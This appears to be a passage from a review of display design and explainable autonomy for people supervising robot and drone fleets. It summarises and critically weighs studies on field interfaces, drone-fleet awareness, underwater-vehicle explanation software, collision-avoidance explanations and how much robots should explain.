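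A crew member still had to press each robot's power button, and the supervisor still made a go/no-go decision before a robot entered the course. She had much more to do with the first version of Copilot, which required her to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they had worked. This gave her less to remember but more to click. Kaufmann and colleagues then automated more of the steps to reduce her workload instead of shifting it.

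In the first of three runs at the final, the team sent six robots into the course in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the other two runs, the first three robots each took less than a minute. At the earlier Urban Circuit event, without Copilot, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average.

Performance improved greatly, but the comparison was not a controlled test of the display. The course, the crew size and much of the software also changed between the events, and the team had more practice by the later one. Even if Copilot was responsible for the improvement, automating the setup steps may have mattered more than how the screen presented them.

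The team's screen recordings show that the supervisor used the new layout. At the Urban Circuit, RViz had been in the foreground more than half the time. At the final, the supervisor needed RViz only in the last run, to see the robots' maps of the risks around them, which the new application did not show.

The researchers also used the mouse cursor's position as a rough guide to where the supervisor was looking, and found activity in all three columns. But they ignored the cursor whenever it had been still for more than ten seconds, so the method largely misses periods when the supervisor watched without moving the mouse. They did not measure workload or situation awareness, and left a structured assessment of workload to future work.

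### Checking what the robots report

In the Subterranean Challenge, software on the robots recognised objects in camera images and reported their type and location. The MARBLE team had designed its reporting as a rigid process so that the robots would need very little human help. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that some reports gave the wrong object type or location. The team then changed the system so that the supervisor could check a report against the robot's images and map, and correct it before submitting it.

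Ohradzansky and colleagues also added a joystick and a way to send a robot to a chosen point. In some unexpected situations, steering a robot was the only way to get it moving again, though they did not want to do this in normal operation.

CoSTAR concentrated on making the checks faster. Reviewing a report in its old system took about 90 seconds, because the supervisor had to click through several images, compare the location with RViz and type in any corrections as three coordinates. In the new system, she could drag the object to the right place on the map and use keyboard shortcuts, which cut the time to 15 seconds. The team then lowered the confidence threshold at which the software flagged an object, so the supervisor could check nearly six times as many possible objects in the same total time.

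The faster display let the team search more thoroughly, but it did not give the supervisor more time to watch the robots. In two of the three runs at the final, she spent a large part of her time in the application reviewing objects.

MARBLE's account also says that the supervisor's workload "increased substantially" with the number and complexity of the robots. The team added a dedicated view for each robot and a main window showing all of them on the merged map. It says these changes drastically reduced the workload, but it reports no measurements, so this is the team's impression. The supervisor's discovery of the false reports is firmer evidence, because it led to a specific change in the system. It also suggests that displays should make it easy to see the images on which a robot bases its conclusions.

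### Five, ten and fifteen drones on one display

FleetScape provides the measurements that the field accounts lack, though they come from a simulator. Its main element is a "sandtable", a miniature 3D model of the buildings, which the pilot sees through a headset. The model shows the drones, their inspection points, the boundaries around the buildings and the surfaces they have scanned so far. A flat map, a text status board and a camera panel float around it.

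The six pilots each ran three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones. They had to keep the drones safe and cover as many of the 532 inspection points as possible. The experimenters paused each mission three times for a freeze probe.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe: mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Freeze probe: drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
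| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Self-rated workload (Bedford scale, maximum 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (higher is better) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The pilots' knowledge of individual drones fell sharply between five and ten drones, while their knowledge of the mission held up better. When they were asked which buildings had drones working on them, which was part of the mission score, their scores rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with 15. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the display of scanned surfaces. A simpler explanation is that there were only five buildings, so "all of them" was more likely to be the right answer with 15 drones. The pilots' score for knowing how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

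Total output rose with fleet size, while pilots' awareness fell. Multiplying the figures per drone by the size of the fleet gives about 198 points covered with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15, but pilots knew much less about the state of each drone with 15 than with five. The largest fleet covered about 90% of the available points, so some of the drop in output per drone may have come from drones running short of work. A company that measured only output would choose 15 drones, and might not notice the pilots' reduced awareness until several drones had problems at once.

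GPS faults became more frequent as the fleet grew, so the pilots had more problems to handle as well as more drones to watch. The researchers tested only the sandtable, so the study can't show whether it works better than an ordinary screen.

However, the pilots liked it, rating its usefulness at 5.3, its ease of use at 5.5 and their intention to use it at 6.0 on seven-point scales. They relied mainly on the sandtable, used the status board to respond to alerts, and turned to the flat map when they could not tell which way to rotate the 3D one. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for real flights, but some amateurs preferred 15, including one who found covering most of the area the most satisfying. These preferences did not simply follow the awareness scores.

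### Displays shared by several operators

When two people share a fleet, each also needs to know what the other is doing, or they may send the same robot to different places. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) tested how a display can help. Eighteen students worked in pairs, using nine small robots to move objects to a goal area for points in eight-minute games. Each student held a tablet that showed the robots through its camera. The students commanded the robots directly, which is more hands-on than most fleet supervision.

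Each pair played once with each of four displays:

- **No transparency:** the students could send commands but received no information back.
- **Central transparency:** labels and arrows on the robots in the camera image showed each one's status and heading. A student could also see the partner's commands as they happened, but only by pointing the camera at the robot or object concerned.
- **Peripheral transparency:** panels at the edges of the screen showed which robots and objects were in use and which robots had faults. A student could mark an object as reserved, and a text log listed the partner's last three actions.
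- **Mixed transparency:** the screen showed both sets of information.

Scores did not differ significantly between the displays. The pairs improved from game to game as they learned the task, which may have hidden an effect of the display.

The students did rate the displays differently. They rated the mixed display highest for the amount and quality of its information, and for helping them understand their partner's intentions and actions. For understanding what the robots were doing, they rated the central display highest and the mixed display third, above only the one with no transparency. The extra panels may have helped people follow each other but made the robots harder to follow. This is tentative, because the statistical test shows only that ratings differed somewhere among the four displays, not which displays differed from each other.

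No display was best on every measure of workload and trust. The students reported the most effort with no transparency and the least with the mixed display, but they were least frustrated with the peripheral display and rated it highest for overall trust. Mental demand did not differ significantly. When Patel and colleagues added up the rankings across their measures, the mixed display came first by a narrow margin, with 43.5 points against 40 for the central display and 39 for the peripheral one. Its lead was much larger when the students ranked the displays by preference.

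Operators in the same room can also talk. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had 18 students play the same game under four conditions: talking and gesturing, sharing information only through the display, both, and neither. The students rated the information they had as best when they could use both, followed by talking alone. Talking alone ranked first for understanding a partner's intentions. For how predictable and reliable the system seemed, using both ranked first, followed by the display alone and then talking alone. The conditions did not differ significantly on any of the six workload ratings or on the students' sense of what the robots were doing. Talking seems to have helped the students coordinate without making the robots easier to understand.

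## How an explanation of robot behaviour is produced

A status display can take a robot's depth, battery level and current task straight from its messages. Explaining why the robot did something is harder, because its software may never have recorded the reason in a form a supervisor could read. Designers therefore write separate software to work out the reason from the robot's records.

Underwater vehicles are a common test case. GPS signals don't reach a submerged vehicle, so it estimates its position from its own movements, and the error tends to grow until it surfaces for a fix. A supervisor who sees the vehicle break off a journey and start climbing in a spiral can't tell from the spiral alone whether it is going up for a fix or moving to its normal travelling depth. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) point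 out that an experienced operator could think of several reasons for such a change, while a novice might not be able to think of any. They worry that operators who don't understand a vehicle will trust it less and interrupt missions unnecessarily.

### From the vehicle's log to a sentence

Software that explains the spiral has to do four things. The times and depths here are invented.

1. It records events and state changes. The log shows that the vehicle reached the edge of an area named Survey0 at 10:41, that its GPS behaviour started at 10:42, and that it has since climbed from 16 metres to nine.
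2. It identifies the cause. The vehicle is climbing because it wants a GPS fix, and it wants a fix because the survey is about to start.
3. It selects what to say. The full chain of causes runs back through the growing position error to the mission plan, but the supervisor probably needs only one or two links.
4. It phrases the result: "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix at the start of Survey0."

Gavriilidis and colleagues store the selected content as a behaviour, a cause and a time before turning it into words. Separating content from wording makes errors easier to trace, and the same content could be shown as a picture. The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) lists both images and language as ways to present an explanation.

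The later steps can't recover information that the first one missed. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) note that contact with underwater robots is intermittent, which can leave more than one possible explanation of what they are doing. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) shows how the chat agent MIRIAM handled this. When a user asked why a vehicle was spiralling up, MIRIAM offered two possible reasons with medium confidence: a GPS fix, or a move to the vehicle's safe depth of five metres. When the user asked again after more data had arrived, MIRIAM gave only the GPS fix, with high confidence. In another example, the vehicle was spiralling because it was moving to its safe depth. The user asked why it wasn't taking a GPS fix, and MIRIAM replied that the vehicle wasn't allowed to on that leg of the mission.

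### Four ways to find the cause

The most direct method is to read the condition that triggered a state change. In an example from Gavriilidis and colleagues' 2022 paper, completing a survey triggers a journey to the next waypoint, and a GPS behaviour can interrupt that journey until the vehicle has updated its position. This method requires no guessing if the control software has explicit conditions like these and logs which one fired.

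The robot's log must record which condition triggered the behaviour, not only which conditions were true. Suppose an underwater vehicle surfaces when its estimated position error passes 20 metres or its battery falls below 25%, and both happen within a second. Software that has only the two readings may pick the wrong trigger. Even the correct trigger can be unhelpful, because a supervisor who learns that the error passed 20 metres still doesn't know whether the position fix matters to the survey or could wait.

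Tracing a plan's goals can supply that purpose. The method suits robots controlled by a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which is software that explicitly represents its beliefs about the world, its long-term goals and its current goals. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose such an agent for robots at nuclear sites. The agent chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. A component called the Explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the plan that each event triggered. It answers a question by tracing the action back through these records.

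The design also covers actions the robot has not taken. An inspector might ask why a rover can't go to a particular waypoint. The Explainer would have the agent evaluate the instruction to go there without carrying it out, find what blocks it, and report that the waypoint is too close to a drum of radioactive waste.

Tracing goals works only if every part of the robot sends its information to the part that produces explanations. If a separate safety system turned the rover without informing the agent, the Explainer might cite a goal that the rover was pursuing but that had nothing to do with the turn. Luckcuck and colleagues left building the system to future work, so their examples of how it should operate can't show how often its explanations would be right.

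In a third method, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had an expert watch videos of missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud, then turned the explanations into a decision tree. When a user asks why the vehicle did something, the software compares the tree with the mission's status and history, lists the reasons that fit and gives each a confidence level. The method needs an expert's time but no access to the vehicle's decision-making code, so it works with any kind of control software. The expert came from the same group as the operators, so the explanations should suit the way operators already think.

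The result is an expert's theory of the vehicle, which may be wrong or go out of date. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, note that companies keep adding behaviours and states to their vehicles, so the explanation software needs updating too. If a new version of the vehicle also surfaced to send data, explanations from the old tree would still give a GPS fix or a change of depth as the reason for the climb.

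The fourth method is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that learns from examples to predict what the robot will do in a given state. Researchers then treat the inputs that led to each prediction as the reasons for the robot's action. This method requires plenty of recorded behaviour, and the records must include whatever the robot's decisions depend on.

A surrogate can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a vehicle surfaces whenever its position error passes 20 metres, and in all the training missions this happened just as a survey began. A surrogate without access to the position error could learn to attribute surfacing to the start of a survey. Its predictions would be correct for all those missions, and its explanation would sound sensible. But if the vehicle later surfaced halfway through a long survey, the supervisor would get either no warning or the wrong reason.

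### A surrogate model tested on two boats

Gavriilidis and colleagues (2023) describe the surrogate method from the robot's log to the sentence that explains its behaviour. They worked with SeeByte, which makes control software for marine vehicles, and simulated missions on the Charles River in Boston. One uncrewed boat carried out the planned tasks while another looked for obstacles.

Ten simulated missions produced 5,056 records. Each record gave the boat's behaviour, such as surveying, travelling or avoiding an obstacle, and five facts about its state, including its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. The researchers had interviewed an expert to learn how the boats choose between behaviours, so even this method drew on some expert knowledge.

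In one study, researchers trained five types of model to predict which of six behaviours a boat was carrying out. A decision tree was correct 89.8% of the time and a neural network 89.9%. The researchers chose the tree because people can read its rules directly. They also calculated Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the difference between a model's expected output and its actual prediction. A rule-based program then turned the behaviour and its apparent cause into a sentence.

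In a later trial with real boats, the tree was right for 99% of 1,331 records. Its accuracy was higher than in the simulations, but the trial left out the holding-position behaviour, which the tree had sometimes confused with others. Successive records from one trial also tend to be alike, so the 1,331 records amount to far fewer independent tests.

The remaining errors were all between surveying and travelling. The researchers suspect that their data lacked an internal state needed to mark the switch from one to the other. These errors matter because a supervisor is most likely to ask for a reason when a vehicle has just changed what it is doing. In one example from a simulated mission, the software produced a false explanation although the boat had already begun its survey.

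The accuracy figures also measure only whether the tree predicted the right behaviour, not whether it found the right cause. The paper gives some reason to doubt that it did. In the failed case, the tree used three inputs, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction to the current objective alone. Both accounts describe the surrogate, so neither can show directly what the boat's own software did.

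### Why this manoeuvre and not that one

Even when the software has found the right causes, it has to choose which ones to include in the explanation. One way is to consider what the supervisor expected. Someone who asks why a ship is turning right often has another option in mind, such as turning left. A contrastive explanation compares the system's choice with an alternative and gives a reason for preferring that choice.

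In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) produced explanations for a system that steers ships away from collisions. In this human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor approves it or takes control.

The system's planner tries out many combinations of course and speed, predicts the result of each and gives it a cost. The total is the sum of seven costs, which cover collision risk, breaches of the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous ones. The planner proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software calculates the following for each cost and selects the one with the highest result:

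advantage = alternative's cost − proposed manoeuvre's cost

The table uses three of the costs, with invented values, to compare a proposed turn to starboard (right) with a turn to port (left).

| Cost | Proposed starboard turn | Alternative port turn | Advantage of starboard turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Leaving the planned course | 9 | 5 | −4 |
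| Total | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The software would give the rules as the reason for the starboard turn, because that is where the turn has its biggest advantage. A cost of 12 means little to a navigator, so the software would put the number of the relevant rule into a prepared sentence. If the biggest advantage had been in collision risk, it would have given the distance at which the ships would pass.

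The software uses only the costs on which the proposed manoeuvre does better, which keeps the explanation short but makes it one-sided. It would leave out that the port turn stays closer to the planned course. The supervisor gets the best argument for accepting the manoeuvre and none against it, although Jose and colleagues' screen did list the course and speed of each option, so she could work out some of the drawbacks herself.

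Four experienced mariners tried the system. All held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four simulated encounters, two with one other ship and two with several, and accepted or declined the manoeuvre proposed in each. The screen compared this manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative that the researchers chose.

The mariners generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that they gave enough information to make a decision. Their answers about reacting quickly also suggested that the explanations added to their workload, probably because they had more to read. One mariner paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the ship's path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships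 were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request, though the mariners disagreed about when the explanations should appear.

In one encounter with two approaching ships, three of the four mariners declined the proposed manoeuvre and the fourth accepted it. The three wanted to contact the other ships and choose the alternative shown on the screen, even though it broke one of the collision rules.

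The study provides early feedback from people who know the job, but little evidence about how explanations affect their decisions. Everyone saw explanations in every encounter, so there were no decisions made without them to compare. Participants could pause and rewind the video, and the researchers did not score their performance. Jose and colleagues also warn of a novelty effect, meaning that participants may have rated the explanations highly because they were new. The ratings may fall as supervisors get used to the explanations.

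### How many reasons, and in how much detail

When several reasons are possible, the software can give all of them or only the most likely, and it can describe each briefly or in detail. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) tested some of these combinations with MIRIAM, using two terms from earlier research on music recommendations. Completeness meant how many of the possible reasons the software gave, and soundness meant how much detail it gave about each. A "low soundness" explanation in this experiment was therefore brief, but not necessarily false.

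The 21 participants worked on software for underwater vehicles, in jobs such as operator and engineer. The researchers divided them into three groups of seven. Each person watched three videos of missions in which a user questioned MIRIAM. For the spiralling vehicle, the groups saw these first answers:

- Several detailed reasons: the vehicle was taking a GPS fix at the start of Survey0 to improve the quality of the data, or moving to its safe depth of five metres.
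- One detailed reason: the GPS fix, with the same detail.
- Several brief reasons: the vehicle was taking a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth.

After each video, participants rated how much the explanations had improved their mental model, meaning their understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked.

| Average result | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
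|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (maximum 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (maximum 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (maximum 7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust in the system (maximum 100%) | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either alternative on both questions about understanding. There were no significant differences in trust or in whether the explanations were worth reading. In the music research, the most detailed and complete explanations had worked best. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their own participants did not need the detail because they already knew so much about underwater vehicles.

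The experiment provides stronger evidence for keeping explanations brief than for giving several reasons. The first and third groups saw the same number of reasons and differed only in detail, and the brief version clearly did better. The first two groups differed only in the number of reasons, and the gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No group saw a single brief reason, which would be the quickest to read.

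The ratings also changed from one video to the next. In the second video, MIRIAM's first choice of reason was wrong. People who had seen only that reason were affected more than the others, perhaps because MIRIAM seemed to have changed its explanation. Yet this group's self-rated understanding of how the vehicles worked rose over the three videos and ended as the highest of the three groups.

The participants rated their own understanding, but no factual questions tested it. The statistics also seem to pool each person's ratings from three videos, which would count seven people as 21. Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020), in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, later wrote that the explanations had "marginally improved" operators' mental models. Even that may overstate the effect, since the earlier study had no group without explanations for comparison.

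However, people may sometimes prefer longer explanations. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 people, in which participants often preferred explanations that mentioned the robot's goal. In the larger study, the researchers suspected that these explanations might have done well because they were longer and more detailed. How much detail supervisors want may depend on how much time they have.

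### Templates and language models

MIRIAM phrases its answers by filling in prepared sentences, or templates. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates because customers such as the military and energy companies did not want the wording to vary. The wording does, however, change with MIRIAM's confidence, with one level for confidence above 80%, another for 40% to 80% and a third for below 40%. Some users suggested informally that words such as "likely" made them less confident in the system. This may be a drawback in an emergency, but expressing uncertainty is partly meant to have that effect.

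A template can express only what its author planned for. A language model can describe an unexpected combination of events more naturally, but it may also add a plausible reason that is not in the log. For example, if the log contains only a GPS fix and the start of a survey, a sentence about saving battery power would be made up. Designers can guard against this by checking each sentence against the logged behaviour and cause.

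In 2024, Gavriilidis and colleagues compared styles of explanation and fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples of the task) to write updates during a mission. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. Gavriilidis's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, covers templates and language models, as well as causal, counterfactual and contrastive explanations. It reports satisfactory results from using surrogates and language models to approximate a robot's decision-making, and identifies the explanation styles that most improved situation awareness.

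Using a language model to approximate a robot's decision-making is riskier than using it only to word a cause that other software has found. If one model does both, a fluent explanation may hide a mistake about the cause, and there may be no separate record to check the explanation against.

### True explanations of false beliefs

A robot can explain its reasoning accurately and still mislead the supervisor about the world. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, a rover in a nuclear waste store is driving towards waypoint B when its agent interprets some sensor data as an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. When asked why, the rover reports that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not hit obstacles. This explains the detour correctly even if the "obstacle" was a reflection on a wet floor. Better logging or a more accurate surrogate would not change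 the explanation, because the rover misread the sensor data before it decided to change course.

Confidence levels can make this worse. When MIRIAM gives a reason with high confidence, the rating applies to its explanation of why the vehicle acted. A supervisor who reads "avoiding an obstacle (high confidence)" could easily take it to mean that the obstacle is almost certainly there.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check software, has a similar limit. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend BDI agents partly because engineers can prove things about their decisions, for example that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. Such a proof doesn't show that the belief is true, so it would hold even if the robot were in the wrong room.

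Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle along with the explanation. Their wording, "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle", also helps by reminding her that the obstacle is the robot's interpretation. Jose and colleagues' study could not test whether supervisors catch errors in such interpretations, because its simulated system always had the exact positions of the other ships.

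A camera may not help with the underwater vehicle. The explanation "doing a GPS fix at the start of Survey0" gives the right reason for the spiral, but the location in it comes from the vehicle's own estimate of its position, and the vehicle is surfacing because that estimate may be wrong. If the estimate is off by 200 metres, the supervisor will find out only when the fix arrives.

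## How much to explain when several robots act at once

A supervisor can read only one explanation at a time. If a drone slows down because of mist, she can spend ten seconds reading why and lose very little. But if another drone starts following a person in that time, she may miss the chance to check whether the person is really there. Designers of fleet displays therefore have to decide how much each robot should explain, and when.

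In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied how much to explain when several robots act at once. They used DroneResponse, a system that uses several drones to search for people in emergencies.

### The DroneResponse display

The screen has a map of the drones' flight paths and, on the right, a panel with each drone's status and video stream. Each drone has its own colour in both places. The drones can change what they are doing without approval. A drone flies lower and slower in mist, rain or snow so that its camera can still pick out people, and it switches from searching to tracking when its software detects a person with enough confidence. If its battery runs low, it returns home or lands nearby.

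Agrawal and Cleland-Huang made explanations appear on the screen automatically because they thought drone missions left users too little time to ask for reasons, as users of the chat agent MIRIAM do. In their first design, a pop-up beside the drone's icon named the event, and a larger box showed the drone's response, the reason for it, and details such as the new speed and altitude. They showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students on a drone software course. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them.

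The researchers then made four changes:

- They put the video frames behind a drone's decision inside its explanation box, so the supervisor could check the decision without looking elsewhere.
- They showed the full box only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. Otherwise, the drone's entry in the side panel just got a coloured border.
- They paired each event with the drone's response in a short pop-up next to its icon on the map.
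- They made a controller icon and a request for manual control blink when a drone needed a person to take over.

### Five videos of drones at work

To test the new design, the researchers recorded five simulated missions of about 90 seconds each. In some of them, a drone reported something that was not there. Seventy-eight crowd workers with no drone experience each watched one video, and seven people who flew or developed drones watched all five. The researchers froze each video after a drone explained its behaviour. Participants then described what was happening and answered questions about it. The figures in the table are for the crowd workers.

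| Video | What the drones reported | Was it true? | Questions answered correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No | 23% | 66.0 |
| 2 | Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | Mist and a person, with minimal explanations | Only the person | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| 4 | Mist and a person, with detailed explanations | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a change of route | Yes, both | 49% | 74.0 |

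Everyone who watched the second video understood what the drone had done and why. Two simultaneous events were much harder to follow. With minimal explanations, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Six of the seven experts noticed both responses in the minimal version. In the detailed version, five experts found the person but were unsure about the other event.

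The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. One crowd worker saw the report of mist but did not check it because they were making sure two drones flying near each other were at different altitudes. The researchers treat this as a failure to validate an event, though a real supervisor might have been right to check the collision risk first.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that an explanation should contain only what the supervisor needs for an immediate decision. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak. If the 78 crowd workers were spread evenly, about 16 people watched each video, and the gap between 64% and 48% represents only two or three people. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 34 percentage points.

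The researchers also discarded 31 crowd workers' responses for being vague or irrelevant. In a test of whether people can describe what happened, some of those responses may have come from the people who understood least. If more of them came from one video than another, the comparison would change. (The numbers don't quite add up either, since the exclusions listed would leave 75 people instead of 78.)

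The workload ratings do not show that the extra detail was a burden. The median rating was slightly lower with detailed explanations (84.5) than with minimal ones (86.0). It was lower still for the fifth video, which also had two events. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang think this was because viewers did not have to keep switching between the map and the video streams. The fifth video was also the only one of the three in which both drones were right, so viewers did not have to make sense of a false report.

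Two of the design recommendations go further than the evidence. Nobody in the final study used the old display, so the researchers had no comparison to support their claim that pairing events with responses, grouping information and using animated icons improved situation awareness. They also suggest limiting explanations to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported four details on average about a short video. People may be able to use more than that while working.

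The missions were recordings, so nobody could intervene. In the fifth video, all but one of the experts noticed the mechanical failure and said they would have taken control. It is encouraging that they noticed, but the study can't show whether they would have acted in time.

### A false detection that experts accepted

In the first video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. The crowd workers also did much worse on this video than on the one with real mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

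The study cannot show this, because every video included explanations. A test would need to show some people the same false detection without an explanation, leaving only the drone's change of course and the word "tracking" in its status. They might believe that too. Comparing the first two videos shows that people got more wrong when the drone was wrong, but not why they believed it.

The viewers may also have been unable to see the mistake. Participants made 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video streams, 10 of them about the first video. Of that video's viewers, 81% said they had looked at the stream or wanted to. A blurred shape that could be a person is weak evidence against the drone's report, so believing the report was not necessarily automation bias. If the picture was the problem, a closer pass by the drone would help more than a shorter explanation.

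The result is still worrying because only one drone in that video was doing anything unusual, so having to follow several events at once can't explain the experts' mistake. Limiting explanations may help a supervisor notice more events without helping her spot false explanations.

Putting the evidence in the explanation box may not solve this either. Some viewers of the fourth video looked at the pictures in the box instead of the live stream, and one mentioned that the pictures showed the detected person. That person was real, but when a detection is false, the box shows the frames that produced the error, and they may mislead the supervisor too. A later frame or a view from another drone would be a better check.

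### One robot with four ways of communicating

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, included the comparison that the drone study lacked, though with one robot instead of a fleet. In their online experiment, 72 people each worked with a simulated robot, RescueBot, to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order within ten minutes. Participants worked with one of four versions, with 18 people in each group:

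- **Silent:** RescueBot sent a message only when it needed help.
- **Transparent:** it also reported what it was doing and what it had found.
- **Explainable:** it added a reason to each report.
- **Adaptive:** it gave most reasons once and then left them out. When less than five minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages.

Each participant did two versions of the task. In one, the person and the robot each had their own four victims to deliver. In the other, they shared all eight, and RescueBot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from injured girls. The researchers paused each version twice to ask the participant about the robot, a method called a freeze probe.

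| Average result (maximum 100) | Silent | Transparent | Adaptive | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe, separate work | 18.1 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Freeze probe, shared work | 56.3 | 59.1 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Workload, separate work | 39.4 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| Workload, shared work | 44.6 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.2 |

When the person and the robot worked separately, reporting what the robot was doing raised the average awareness score by 24 points, and adding reasons raised it by less than five more. When they shared the work, even people with the silent robot scored fairly well, probably because they had to pay attention to it, and only people with the explainable version scored significantly higher. Scores did not differ significantly among the three versions that reported their status in either task.

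Part of the explainable version's lead may come from the questions. In the shared task, two of the eight questions asked which victims RescueBot could not carry and which it could not identify. RescueBot stated both limits when it gave its reasons, for example that it was "forbidden to carry critically injured adults". Those two questions were worth 25 points, and the lead over the silent version was about 15. It is useful for a supervisor to know what a robot can't do, but these limits are fixed and she could learn them in training. The two questions are therefore a poor test of whether repeated explanations help her follow a changing situation.

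How RescueBot communicated didn't significantly affect workload or team performance. So one robot can explain every action without obviously overloading anybody, at least in a simple task. This is consistent with the drone study, where the difficulty came from simultaneous events. Ten robots that each explained as much as RescueBot would send ten times as many messages, often at the same moment.

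Explanations made people rely more on the robot. Verhagen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of victims that the participant found first but RescueBot rescued, and this share was higher with the explainable and adaptive versions than with the silent one. Relying on RescueBot was safe because it asked for help when it could not identify a victim instead of guessing. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations would also lead people to rely on a robot that was wrong.

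### Explaining automatically or when asked

A robot could also explain its actions only when the supervisor asks. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested this in a collapsed building they made in the video game Minecraft. Sixty participants each watched the view from a robot's camera and marked victims and structural damage on a paper map. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and used a script to answer text messages. In each mission, the robot left its planned route when it met blocked passages and new openings.

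The researchers originally planned three strategies, in which the robot would always explain its detours, explain them only when asked, or never explain them. But in pilot tests, most people did not ask. The researchers then added a fourth group, which also had to ask for explanations but began training by asking the robot a question. These participants asked more questions in the missions, but the extra questions were mostly about the robot's location and progress, and the number of "why" questions did not increase.

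The strategy had no significant overall effect on how many victims participants recorded correctly, how accurately they marked the damage, or their workload. Participants who always got explanations drew more accurate maps than those trained to ask questions. However, this result was not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots both volunteer explanations and answer questions. They base this partly on a statistical model in which a moderate number of explanations was associated with better performance and more accurate maps. But they counted only answers to "why" questions, not explanations the robot volunteered, so the model provides little guidance on how many explanations a robot should volunteer.

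The explanations may have made so little difference because participants could often see the reason on the video. If the robot's camera shows rubble across a corridor, a message that the corridor is blocked adds nothing. The researchers suggest that participants needed an explanation mainly when they had missed the obstacle. A fleet supervisor can't watch every camera, so she would miss far more. Explanations might therefore be more useful to her than they were to the participants.

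### Explanations in a preferred style

Designers can also vary the kind of reason a robot gives. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kap (2022) tried to match the explanations to the person's role as team leader. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the participant supervised a search robot and then a rescue robot. The robots acted on their own in some situations and gave or asked for advice in others.

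Kap first asked people to rank five types of explanation for different situations. Naming the most important factor in the decision ranked highest in every situation, although Kap had expected the favourite to vary. Always using that type would not have been adaptive, so the robots in the main experiment alternated between the two highest-ranked types for each kind of situation. For example, a robot acting on its own sometimes named the main factor and sometimes compared its choice with an alternative. A comparison group got explanations in randomly chosen styles.

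The 46 participants rated the adapted explanations significantly more satisfying, and they found the robots that gave them easier to understand and more trustworthy. But the group that received adapted explanations did not perform significantly better. It saved an average of 36.2% of the survivors, compared with 34.4% in the other group, and scored 83.9 for situation awareness, compared with 82.1. In effect, the experiment compared popular explanations with random ones, because the robots did not adjust to what the team leader knew or how busy she was. It therefore does not show whether explanations that did adjust would improve performance.

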